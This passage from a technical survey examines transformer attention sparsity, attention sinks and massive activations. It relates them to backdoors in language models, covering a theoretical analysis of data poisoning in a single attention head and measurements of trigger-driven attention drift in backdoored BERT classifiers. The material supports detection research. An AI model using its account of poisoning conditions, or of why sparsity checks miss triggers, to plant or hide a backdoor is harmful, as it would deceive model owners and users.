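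The paper extends this to whole transformers. It assumes a finite set of possible input vectors, continuous layers, a temperature above zero and heads that attend over the whole text. Under those conditions, the scores in every layer stay within fixed limits, so every weight in a row of the attention matrix falls below any given threshold ε if the text is long enough.

Deng and colleagues call a row (ε, 0)-sparse, the sparsest result possible, when no weight in it exceeds ε. A row that spreads attention evenly over 1,000 tokens gives each a weight of 0.001, so it meets that definition for ε = 0.001. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The number of weights below a fixed threshold can rise because one token receives most of the attention or because attention is spread thinly over many tokens, but entropy distinguishes the two cases.

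Veličković and colleagues demonstrated the spreading by training a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then giving it larger sets. Average accuracy over ten runs fell from 98.6% for 16 items to 89.7% for 128, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384. Sharpening the softmax according to each row's entropy helped only slightly, raising accuracy for 1,024 items to 57.7%. A backdoor trained on short texts might weaken in long ones in the same way, though an attacker could include long texts in the poisoned data.

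Real texts may never be long enough to approach the limit the theorem describes. Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in two Google language models, Gemma 2B and 7B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the gap averaged 5.69 and reached 14.78. At that length, a gap of 5.69 allows an attention weight of at most 0.07 on any one token, while a gap of 14.78 allows 0.998. A head with the larger gap could keep half its attention on one token until the text reached about 2.6 million tokens. Bounded scores therefore limit concentration in the average head but hardly limit it in the sharpest heads, where a trigger might have its effect.

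Training also widens the gap. The paper shows that the size of the query and key matrices and the length of the token vectors limit the gap, so sharp attention needs large weights. Tarzanagh and colleagues' analysis, which follows a model through training on a fixed set of texts, predicts that training makes those weights grow. The paper instead examines a finished model as the text gets longer.

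Some models are built to offset the spreading. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) lists several methods that adjust the scores to preserve useful sparsity as texts get longer, including YaRN and scalable softmax. If a model multiplies every score by ln n, a lead of s becomes s ln n, and the leading weight is n^s / (n^s + n − 1). For a lead of 1.5, this weight rises from 0.82 with 20 tokens to 0.97 with 1,000, while for a lead of 0.5 it falls from 0.19 to 0.03. The assumption of fixed score limits does not hold for such a model.

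The required multiplier depends on how close other tokens' scores are to the highest score. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds that independent Gaussian scores need a multiplier of order √(ln n), while models with more regularly arranged token vectors need ln n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the difference by counting how many tokens score within each distance of the highest score. Below a critical multiplier, attention remains mixed across the top tokens, and above it the row's entropy collapses. By this reasoning, a trigger that scores well above every other token needs a smaller multiplier to dominate attention than an ordinary word whose score is close to many others.

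### A backdoor in a single attention head

*Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Wang and Arora, 2025) applies the token-selection model to a backdoor. Wang and Arora use the same single head as Tarzanagh and colleagues, with a vector p appended to the text, and train p by gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard measure of classification error.

Each artificial text has T tokens and a label y of +1 or −1, with equal probability. A set of relevant tokens carries a fixed signal vector for the label, μ₊₁ or μ₋₁, plus Gaussian noise. All other tokens are only noise. To poison a text, the attacker replaces some of the irrelevant tokens with αμ̃₋y, a trigger vector that points to the opposite label, and changes the training label to −y. The relevant tokens are unchanged, so a poisoned text contains both the genuine signal for y and a trigger for −y. The vectors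 μ̃ and μ have the same length, so α is the strength of the trigger relative to the genuine signal. A fraction β of the training data is poisoned.

The theorem requires the trigger strength α to exceed a limit that rises as poisoned texts become rarer and as the ratio of relevant to trigger tokens grows. It also requires the poisoned share β to stay below a limit that falls as the trigger gets stronger or the text gets longer. Both conditions can be met when α is proportional to the text length T and β is proportional to 1/T², with the ratio of relevant to trigger tokens held constant.

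With enough training, the model then, with high probability, gives every training text its training label, including the poisoned ones. Under further conditions on the course of training, the backdoor also succeeds on new texts by both of the usual measures. The model mislabels a new clean text with probability at most δ, and it gives a new text with the trigger its original label with probability at most δ. Here δ is a small failure probability, not a gap between scores.

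Wang and Arora tested three settings on synthetic data, each with one relevant token and one trigger token per poisoned text.

| Trigger strength α | Poisoned share β | Accuracy on clean texts | Triggered texts given the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 69.1% | 0% |

In the second setting, a trigger no stronger than the genuine signal had no effect. In the third, the attack always worked but damaged the model enough for an owner to notice. A likely reason is that attention to the genuine signal raises the loss on poisoned texts, so a large share of poisoned texts makes that signal harder to learn.

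A hypothetical 20-token text shows how trigger strength affects attention. Suppose that, under a trained vector p, the relevant token scores 3 above the noise and a trigger of strength 1 scores 1.5 above it. On a clean text, the relevant token gets 0.51 of the attention. Adding the trigger at strength 1 gives the trigger 0.11 and the relevant token 0.47, so the label stays the same. At strength 4, with p unchanged, the trigger scores 6 above the noise and gets 0.91 of the attention, while the relevant token gets 0.05.

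Trigger strength also affects the output directly, because a longer trigger vector adds more to the output per unit of attention. At strength 4, the trigger can outweigh the relevant token with just over a quarter of that token's attention weight if their unscaled effects on the output are equal and opposite. The theorem guarantees that the label changes, which can happen without the trigger holding most of the attention.

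### From one head to a full transformer

The single-head model uses the output of only one attending token, so it cannot represent a pattern in which many ordinary tokens attend to the trigger, or one in which trigger tokens attend mainly to one another. Its predictions about p's attention therefore do not extend to column means or prompt-to-trigger attention. Tarzanagh and colleagues list the extension to a full self-attention layer, and to several trainable tokens, as open problems.

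A token's label value also has no fixed meaning in a deep model. In the single head, v directly determines whether a token helps, but in a transformer the usefulness of the information a head moves depends on every later layer, and other heads can duplicate or cancel it. One head might detect the trigger and another carry the result to the output, or many heads might each contribute a little. The residual stream also keeps the trigger's information at the trigger's own position, even if no head attends to it.

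Trigger strength is also hard to translate. An attacker inserting a word into a review must choose from a fixed vocabulary, so they can't simply multiply the word's vector by 4. Veličković and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the model, limits their length when it is applied just before the queries and keys are computed. Training could still give a trigger a high score through the key-query weights, but Wang and Arora's conditions on α don't give the number of poisoned reviews needed.

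Guarantees tend to be weaker for models with more layers. For the task with one marked position, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* proves that a single-layer model needs a sink at every unmarked position. For a multi-layer model, it proves only that at least one layer has a sink at some unmarked position. The spreading theorem covers many layers, but the text lengths it requires may be far longer than those used in practice.

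Ordinary sparsity and capture by a trigger can come from the same mechanism within one head. A single learned vector selects the relevant token in clean text and the trigger in poisoned text, and softmax concentrates the attention in both cases. This explanation fits the observation by Lyu and colleagues that backdoored BERT models attend normally until the trigger appears. For larger models, it is plausible but unproven. If it is right, looking for unusually sparse attention on clean text is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the head behaves like a clean model's head on that text.

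## What ordinary language models attend to, and why

Clean language models often put most of their attention on a single token, usually the first. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured this in Meta's Llama 3.1 models in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. In the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, about 78% of the 16,128 attention heads put more than 80% of their attention, on average, on the beginning-of-text marker. Such heads are therefore common in clean models, so an investigator needs to know where they normally occur and which tokens they attend to.

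### The first token in generative models

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* compared models on natural text, on random tokens and on one random token repeated throughout. It counted a head as having a sink when the first token's average attention weight exceeded 0.3. The table shows the share of heads with a sink.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
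| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most sinks persist on random tokens, so the meaning of the first token matters little. In the Llama and Mistral models, they disappear when the same token is repeated, because these models encode position only as the distance between tokens. The paper proves that, in such models, identical tokens at the start of a text have identical vectors, so no single copy stands out. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, which probably explains why most of its sinks survive. Repeated filler is therefore a poor control prompt in a trigger test, because it removes a pattern found in normal prompts.

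The share of heads with an attention sink was almost the same across 17 domains of text. Further training as a chat assistant changed it little in Llama 3 8B but lowered it from 97.5% to 88.3% in Mistral 7B. Because an attacker can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, a backdoored model should be compared with a clean model that has had similar fine-tuning. Otherwise, a shift of this size caused by ordinary fine-tuning could be mistaken for an effect of the backdoor.

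The share of heads found to have sinks depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in only 46% of the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the 99% above for Llama 3 8B. The stricter threshold probably explains much of the gap, though the model versions and prompts also differ. Measuring the average attention weight does not require a threshold. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token received an average of 46.7% of attention in a model with 15 billion parameters, and 83% in one of its layers.

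### Separators and punctuation

BERT has no causal restriction, so its first token is no easier to attend to than any other, and its heads often concentrate their attention on the separator token instead. Clark and colleagues described this in 2019 as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. In their interpretation, a specialized head, such as one that links verbs to their objects, attends to the separator when there is nothing to link. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators generally contribute little to a head's output, which supports this interpretation.

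Generative models also have sinks on full stops and newlines. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace these to the early layers, where such tokens attend mostly to themselves, whatever precedes them. Their vectors then develop much like that of a first token, which can attend only to itself. The tokens that act as sinks differ between models, so a list made for one model may not apply to another.

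A sink in BERT can carry information that a sink in a generative model cannot. The beginning-of-text marker in a generative model never attends to the prompt, so its vector is the same for every prompt and attention to it cannot pass on anything about a trigger. A BERT separator attends to the whole text, and by the later layers its vector may contain information about a trigger elsewhere in the sentence. (In backdoored BERT models, some separator heads also turn to the trigger directly.)

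### Which attention can a model do without?

Since most weights in a row are small, a model can save computation by ignoring many of them. Under Deng and colleagues' theory, for example, a model can drop most entries in long texts with only a small error. But dropping the sink can ruin the model, even though its value vector contributes little. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that Xiao and colleagues found that a model reading a continuous stream of text collapses if the software deletes the first few tokens from its memory.

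This is largely because the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, so a head that was adding almost nothing now adds a mixture of the remaining tokens.

Models with built-in sparse attention also tend to keep the attention sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a selector that chooses which tokens each position can attend to. Many heads still gave substantial weight to the start of the text, although nothing forced the selector to include it.

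Barbero and colleagues measured how much leaving out the initial marker harms models with 120 million parameters. In a model trained with a marker fixed at the start of every text, leaving it out reduced the share of heads with a sink from 90.8% to 0.05%. The loss, which measures the error in predicting the next token, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This is equivalent to going from a choice among about 15 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 1,900. In another model, trained with markers only at the boundaries between documents, leaving out the initial marker raised the loss only from 2.69 to 2.70. About 65% of heads had a sink either way, because the first ordinary word became the sink when the marker was absent.

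### Attention that follows content

Other heads are just as sparse, but because they select particular content. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, such a head attends to "Curie", which helps the model predict the next word. This takes two heads in sequence. The first copies information about each token's predecessor into the residual stream, and the second matches the current token against that information.

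Moving the text a head attends to shows whether the head follows content or attends to a sink. If "Marie Curie" moves to another sentence, an induction head's attention moves with it, while attention to a first-token sink stays on the first token.

Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and to the beginning-of-text marker otherwise. The marker's value vector is the shortest in the text and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head outputs almost nothing by default and a good deal when the previous token is an apostrophe.

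This behavior comes from ordinary training, but it is close to what one would expect of a head that detects a backdoor trigger. A sudden switch in attention from a sink to a particular token is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor by itself.

### The first token as a key bias

Sinks on random first tokens raise the question of what makes a token attractive if its meaning does not. In Llama 3 8B, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens, which should lower its scores. But an attention score also depends on the angle between the query and the key:

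q · k = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ

The first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of most other tokens, and this outweighs its short length.

Suppose a query has length 20 and the head uses vectors of 128 numbers, so it divides scores by √128, or 11.3. A first token whose key has length 10 and a cosine of 0.6 with the query gets a score of 10.6. Another token whose key is twice as long but has a cosine of only 0.1 gets 3.5. In a 200-token text where every other token scores 3.5, the first token receives 86% of the attention.

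Because this advantage applies to almost every query, the paper compares the first token to a key bias, which is a fixed key that belongs to no word and collects spare attention. To test this, the researchers trained small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. In the standard version, 18.2% of heads had a sink on the first token. When each head was given an extra learned key with its value vector fixed at zero, 73.3% of heads had a sink on that key and none had one on the first token, while the loss stayed almost the same (3.72, against 3.73). Adding an extra value vector without a key did not have this effect.

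The extra key attracted a sink only as long as it had little effect on the output. When the researchers gave it a fixed non-zero value vector and made that vector 20 times longer, only 1.5% of heads still had a sink on the extra key, while 25.9% had one on the first token. This supports the idea that models learn during training to send some attention where it won't affect the output.

A sink usually forms at the start of the text, but the experiments also moved it by changing the training data. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, 14.1% of heads had a sink on the second token and 2.0% on the first. The sink also formed on a fixed token placed second or third. When the model did not have to predict the first five tokens, the sink could fall on any of them.

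In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace sinks to averaging. A later token's attention output averages the value vectors of several tokens, which reduces its variance, while the first token attends only to itself. The feed-forward layers then greatly amplify this difference. The researchers also created sinks at arbitrary positions, either by changing which tokens a position could attend to or by increasing the variance of its vector. Concentration on an unusual position can therefore arise without an attacker, although these changes were deliberate and might be rare in normal training.

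Training conditions also affect how many heads have sinks. In the 60-million-parameter models, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and lower learning rates delayed them. They did not appear when the researchers trained for the same number of steps on a much smaller amount of text, reusing it as needed. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, raised the share of heads with a sink from 15.2% at zero to 41.1% at 0.5. At 5.0, the model trained badly and had almost none. Changing how the model encodes position did not prevent sinks, and a model with no position encoding still had them in 20.4% of heads.

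### Sinks as a limit on mixing

The key-bias account explains how a sink works but not why training tends to produce one. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which many layers of attention blend the tokens' vectors until they are hard to tell apart. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares a similar effect in graph neural networks to mixing paint, where the colours first form swirls and eventually become a single colour. Residual connections slow over-mixing by adding each token's own vector back after every layer.

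To study mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change to token i in the input can alter token j's vector after L layers. They prove an upper bound:

‖∂vⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂vᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ × Σ (product of the weights along each path from i to j)

A path has one step per layer. At each step, information either moves from one token to another through attention or stays at the same position, in which case the residual connection adds to the step's weight. C is the largest factor by which any layer can magnify a change. If a sink takes 0.8 of the attention in every head, the weights between ordinary tokens fall to about a fifth. A path with three moves between ordinary tokens then contributes about 1/125 as much to the bound.

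Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a smaller effect, and the proof assumes fixed attention weights, although changing a word would also change the weights. Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best". Without the beginning-of-text marker, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors, and the attention maps became smoother. This agrees with the theory, but Gemma may rely on the marker in other ways, so removing it could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to mixing.

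The theory also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of the same size on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Sinks were nearly absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, although the models' losses were similar. This experiment is better evidence than the Gemma test because each model trained under its own conditions.

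Sinks also became more common with size in the Llama 3.1 family. At the 0.8 threshold, the share of heads with sinks rose from 46.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73.5% at 70 billion and 78.3% at 405 billion. The larger models have more layers, as the theory requires, but they also have more heads and wider vectors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

Sun and colleagues explain the effect of text length differently. They argue that a sink lets a model adjust how much each head contributes, and that it biases some heads towards nearby tokens. The two accounts may be compatible, since a head that attends mostly to the sink also takes in less from distant tokens. On either account, the normal level of concentration depends on training, so a clean model trained on much shorter texts than the suspect model would be a poor comparison for backdoor detection.

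### A sink circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to particular weights in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. This model adds a learned bias b to each query, so one part of the attention score is:

Δⱼ = b · (xⱼWᴷ)

Here xⱼ is the vector at the attended position and Wᴷ is the head's key matrix. This part does not depend on the attending token, so it raises or lowers the score of position j equally for every attending token. In most of the deeper layers, it is unusually large for position 1.

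The cause is in the first layer, whose feed-forward part turns the position vector for position 1 into a signal with very large values in 3 of the model's 768 coordinates. In almost all layers, the query bias and key matrix together also have their greatest effect in these 3 coordinates.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, with equal numbers of reviews, maths problems and programs. In layers 4 to 11, they measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of the text to the first position. A head that spreads its attention evenly would place a weight of about 0.034 on that position.

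| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors in the first layer's feed-forward output | 0.557 |
| Erase the first token's own vector but keep its position | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 0.283 |
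| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Erase the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Erase the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Swapping the processed position signals reduced the attention weight on the first token to what it would be if the head spread its attention evenly, while erasing the token's identity had almost no effect. In GPT-2, the sink therefore comes from the first token's position, not its identity. The random-coordinate control also shows that not just any small damage to the key weights weakens the sink.

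The circuit is incomplete, since removing the query bias left 45% of the original weight. It also doesn't explain sinks in general, because many models have no query bias and others form sinks without position vectors or feed-forward layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training can build a sink from whatever parts a model has. A method that identifies harmless sinks from GPT-2's weights may therefore fail on Llama.

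### Massive activations

The very large values in GPT-2 are massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few token positions. They usually occur at the same positions as sinks. Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggested in 2024 that massive activations cause the sinks.

Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add the extreme values, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and one or a few late layers cancel them with values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the activations appear in the seventh of 36 layers and disappear in the last two.

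In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward layer responsible responds strongly to one direction in its input. Its output in the affected coordinates is roughly:

λ (s · h)²

Here h is the token's normalised vector, s is the special direction and λ is a large number. Doubling the alignment with s therefore makes the output four times as large. A first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt, which pushes it towards s. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when the researchers put them in first position. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text.

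Normalisation then rescales each vector to a standard length before attention. Suppose a vector of 4,096 numbers has two values of 1,000 and the rest are about 1. After normalisation, the two large values are about 45 and the others about 0.045. Everything that distinguished the token has almost vanished, so its key is nearly the same in every prompt. Some heads learn queries that match this key, which makes the token an attention sink in those heads.

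Massive activations can produce an attention sink, but a model can also have sinks without them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, using different kinds of normalisation. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better.

| Normalisation | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
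| Before and after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| After each block, and before it only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| A separate limit on each coordinate | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

The comparisons show only a weak link between the size of the largest activation and how common sinks are. The largest activation fell by as much as 98%, but sinks remained common. With no weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275, while the share of heads with a sink fell to 33.8%.

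Qiu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different change. A learned gate on the value vectors reduced the average largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention, down from 46.7%. They overstate the result by describing the sink as unchanged, but it did persist. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, not a requirement.

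The number of coordinates in each head had a much larger effect. In Sun and colleagues' models, the share of heads with a sink rose from 4.1% with 8 coordinates per head to 46.0% with 128. They attribute this to larger heads having more room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys.

A search of a clean model's residual stream for extreme values will mostly find them at first tokens and punctuation. A trigger that produced extreme values in the middle of a sentence would be unusual. But a trigger could also attract attention without producing them, so their absence would be only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

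### Are sinks necessary?

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* proved that a single-layer softmax model needs a sink for a task in which it must stay inactive at most positions. The proof leaves open whether a model with another way to stay inactive would need one. Qiu and colleagues tested this by adding a gate to each attention head's output:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the vector at the attending position and W holds the gate's learned weights. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When the gate is near zero, the head contributes almost nothing, regardless of its attention weights. Qiu and colleagues compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

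| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| Separate gate for each coordinate | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.8% |
| One gate for each head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.1% |
| Gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.1% |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.0% |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.1% |

The gate in the last row has the same form as the one that nearly removed the sink, except that it can't close, and the first token received almost as much attention as in the model without a gate. This strongly supports the view that heads use the sink to stay inactive. Sun and colleagues also found that gates that respond to the current token suppressed sinks with little effect on perplexity, while fixed gates did not.

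Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in test scores to the extra non-linearity that the gate adds, so the results show that a model can do well without sinks, but not that sinks hurt performance. The difference between the gated and standard models was small on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. When the researchers extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text test and the standard one 31.7. They suspect that the sink adapts poorly to the extension, but offer no rigorous explanation.

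Changing the softmax can also remove the sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* replaced it with a sigmoid for each score, so the weights in a row no longer had to sum to 1. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10. In the smaller models, sigmoid weights that still had to sum to 1 produced sinks in 30.2% of heads. The requirement to sum to 1 therefore seems to matter more than the softmax's exponential function.

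A learned sink, which gives the softmax an extra place to put attention, was less effective in a larger system. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports testing one like the sink in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. It absorbed much of the spare attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the learned sink out of the final design.

These results are consistent with the severe damage that Barbero and colleagues found when they removed the marker. Their model had learned to rely on the marker during training, whereas the gated and sigmoid models had learned another way to stay inactive. Deleting a sink from a trained model therefore can't show whether the model could have learned to work without one.

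Some changes to a trained model's attention sink do no harm. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first token attend to the whole prompt in one layer, so that it carried information about the prompt. Attention to the first token fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL, an image and text model, but by only 2 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy was higher than with the best alternative method in both models, by 1.36 points in Qwen3-VL and 3.60 points in Llama. Llama gained more despite a much smaller change in attention, so the size of an attention shift is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, including when the shift appears with a trigger.

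### The normal range in clean models

In a clean generative model with standard softmax attention, the most attended token is usually the first, with full stops and newlines as secondary sinks. In clean BERT models, many heads are likely to favour separators. In both kinds of model, other heads concentrate on content words and may switch targets abruptly when the text changes.

The pattern across layers is less consistent. Ran-Milo and colleagues left out the first three layers and the last layer of GPT-2 because earlier work had found weaker sinks there. In the Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers were less likely than others to concentrate their attention on the sink. An average over the middle layers could therefore include strong sinks in one model family and weaker ones in another.

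Training length affects attention concentration even among models with the same design. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training text from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens, the share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0% to 63.3%. An ordinary model's attention could therefore look suspiciously concentrated when compared with that of a clean model that had less training.

Models without standard attention need their own baseline. Mamba models carry information in a running state, but researchers can rewrite this process as a table of weights similar to an attention map. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink in these tables that grows stronger in deeper layers. However, Ran-Milo and colleagues cite an earlier Mamba study as evidence that some designs have little or no sink. Until researchers resolve this, it is hard to say whether a strong first-token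 weight in a Mamba model is normal.

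## Attention measurements in backdoored text classifiers

Clean BERT models often concentrate their attention on separator tokens. Four studies from 2021 to 2023 measured what happens to this pattern when a backdoored BERT-type classifier processes text containing its trigger. The models have around 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. In every study, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves and knew where the trigger was, so the results show how a known trigger affects attention but don't establish whether anyone could find an unknown one.

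### Attention focus drifting

The largest set of measurements comes from the 2022 study by Lyu and colleagues, who trained 450 backdoored and 450 clean models on IMDB film reviews. They also trained 200 models each on SST-2 and Yelp reviews and 75 on Amazon reviews, about half of them backdoored. They looked for attention focus heads, in which most tokens share the same main target, and sorted them by that target:

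- A semantic head focuses on a strongly positive or negative word, such as "brilliant".
- A separator head focuses on a comma, a full stop or one of BERT's two special markers (the classification token at the start and the separator token).
- A non-semantic head focuses on any other token.

A head drifts if its main target changes to the trigger when the trigger is added to the text. The table gives the percentage of models with at least one drifting head of each type, listing backdoored models before clean ones.

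| Reviews | Semantic heads | Separator heads | Non-semantic heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 79 / 10 | 86 / 1 | 81 / 18 |
| SST-2 | 74 / 16 | 80 / 1 | 81 / 28 |
| Yelp | 82 / 5 | 93 / 1 | 89 / 12 |
| Amazon | 81 / 8 | 89 / 0 | 91 / 28 |

With this many models, differences in random starting points can't explain the gap. But the head types aren't directly comparable, because the threshold was 36 sentences for separator heads and 5 for the others. If the researchers used the same 80 reviews as for their detector, those thresholds are 45% and 6% of the texts. The stricter threshold may therefore partly explain the very low rate for separator heads in clean models.

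Requiring only one drifting head also makes it easier for a clean model to qualify by chance. If clean models had seven semantic heads, each with an independent 1.5% chance of drifting, about 10% of them would have at least one drifting head, which is the rate for clean models on IMDB. Backdoored IMDB models averaged 4.92 drifting semantic heads. The number of drifting heads might therefore separate the two groups better than a yes-or-no test, but Lyu and colleagues give these counts only for backdoored models.

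In clean models, non-semantic heads drifted more often than other types, in up to 28% of models, possibly because most triggers were neutral words, which these heads already focus on. A head that attends most to the oddest neutral word in a sentence would attend to an inserted one even without a backdoor.

On SST-2, 20% of backdoored models had no drifting separator head and 26% had no drifting semantic head, although the attack almost always succeeded. The study does not give the share with no drifting head of any type, so other heads may have drifted in these models. Still, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* goes too far in describing drift as triggers that "consistently hijack attention".

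### Heads that leave the separator

The average head counts in the backdoored models show which types of focus head the drift comes from. Each cell gives the number of drifting heads out of all focus heads of that type.

| Head type | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 4.92 of 7.04 | 5.70 of 7.16 | 3.44 of 4.36 | 3.55 of 4.13 |
| Separator | 13.91 of 47.34 | about 12.5 of 69.80 | 16.20 of 49.97 | 13.78 of 51.19 |
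| Non-semantic | 7.04 of 10.06 | 6.67 of 8.00 | 7.13 of 8.79 | 5.93 of 7.67 |

On IMDB, 70% of semantic heads drifted but only 29% of separator heads. Separator heads are so common, though, that they still made up the largest group of drifting heads in all four collections. (The paper describes its BERT models as having 8 heads per layer, or 96 in total, whereas the standard version has 144. Separator heads would be about half of the total in the first case and a third in the second.)

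Much of the drift therefore occurs in heads that normally attend to a separator. If attending to a separator is a no-op, as Clark and colleagues proposed, these heads contribute little on an ordinary review, and training on poisoned examples may have taught them to detect the trigger. This would help explain why accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed.

Clean models also have heads that shift attention from a sink to a particular token, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. In the backdoored classifiers, unusually many heads shift their attention to a word that is irrelevant to the review.

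Average entropy fell in drifting heads of all three types, in all four collections. The fall is most informative for separator heads, because their attention already had one main target before the trigger appeared. It suggests that the trigger took an even larger share of their attention than the separator had. The result applies only to these selected heads, not to the whole model.

Lyu and colleagues also report how much attention the trigger received in drifting heads. In backdoored models, the average ranged from 0.19 for non-semantic heads on SST-2 to 0.76 for separator heads on Yelp. In clean models, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.05. The clean-model range is hard to interpret because most clean models had no drifting heads, and the paper does not explain how the averages account for these models.

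For semantic heads on IMDB, the reported average attention weights are 0.52 in backdoored models and 0.02 in clean ones, a 26-fold difference. If these averages count models without a drifting head as zero, dividing by the share of models that drifted gives about 0.66 and 0.2. Among models with a drifting head, the trigger would then receive about three times as much attention in backdoored models as in clean ones.

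### What the average over all heads hides

Drift depends on a threshold, whereas the 2023 study by Lyu and colleagues averages the attention weight each token receives. The study covers BERT models trained for sentiment analysis, with rare strings such as "cf" and "tq" as triggers. The table gives averages over all heads and over the top 1% of heads, with standard deviations for the trigger.

| Model and heads | Tokens in clean texts | Trigger | Other tokens in triggered texts |
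|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, all heads | 0.039 | 0.042 ± 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Backdoored, all heads | 0.040 | 0.125 ± 0.172 | 0.037 |
| Clean, top 1% | 0.071 | 0.210 ± 0.037 | 0.077 |
| Backdoored, top 1% | 0.071 | 0.890 ± 0.048 | 0.077 |

Across all heads, the trigger receives about three times as much attention in the backdoored model as in the clean one. In the top 1% of heads (one or two of 144), it receives nearly all the attention.

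Those few heads explain only part of the increase. If the other 99% gave the trigger as much attention as they do in the clean model, the average would be only 0.05, so more heads must have shifted, many of them less completely. For example, the average and standard deviation would fit a model in which about a fifth of the heads give the trigger 0.48 on average and the rest give it 0.042. Many other distributions would fit too, but a fifth of 144 heads is close to the average of about 25 drifting heads per model in the 2022 study's SST-2 counts.

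The clean model also has heads that favour the inserted word. In its top 1% of heads, the trigger receives an attention weight of 0.210, five times the average over all heads. Some heads may respond to a string like "tq" because it is out of place in a film review. A weight of 0.2 on a suspicious word is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor, but 0.89 is well above what this clean model produced.

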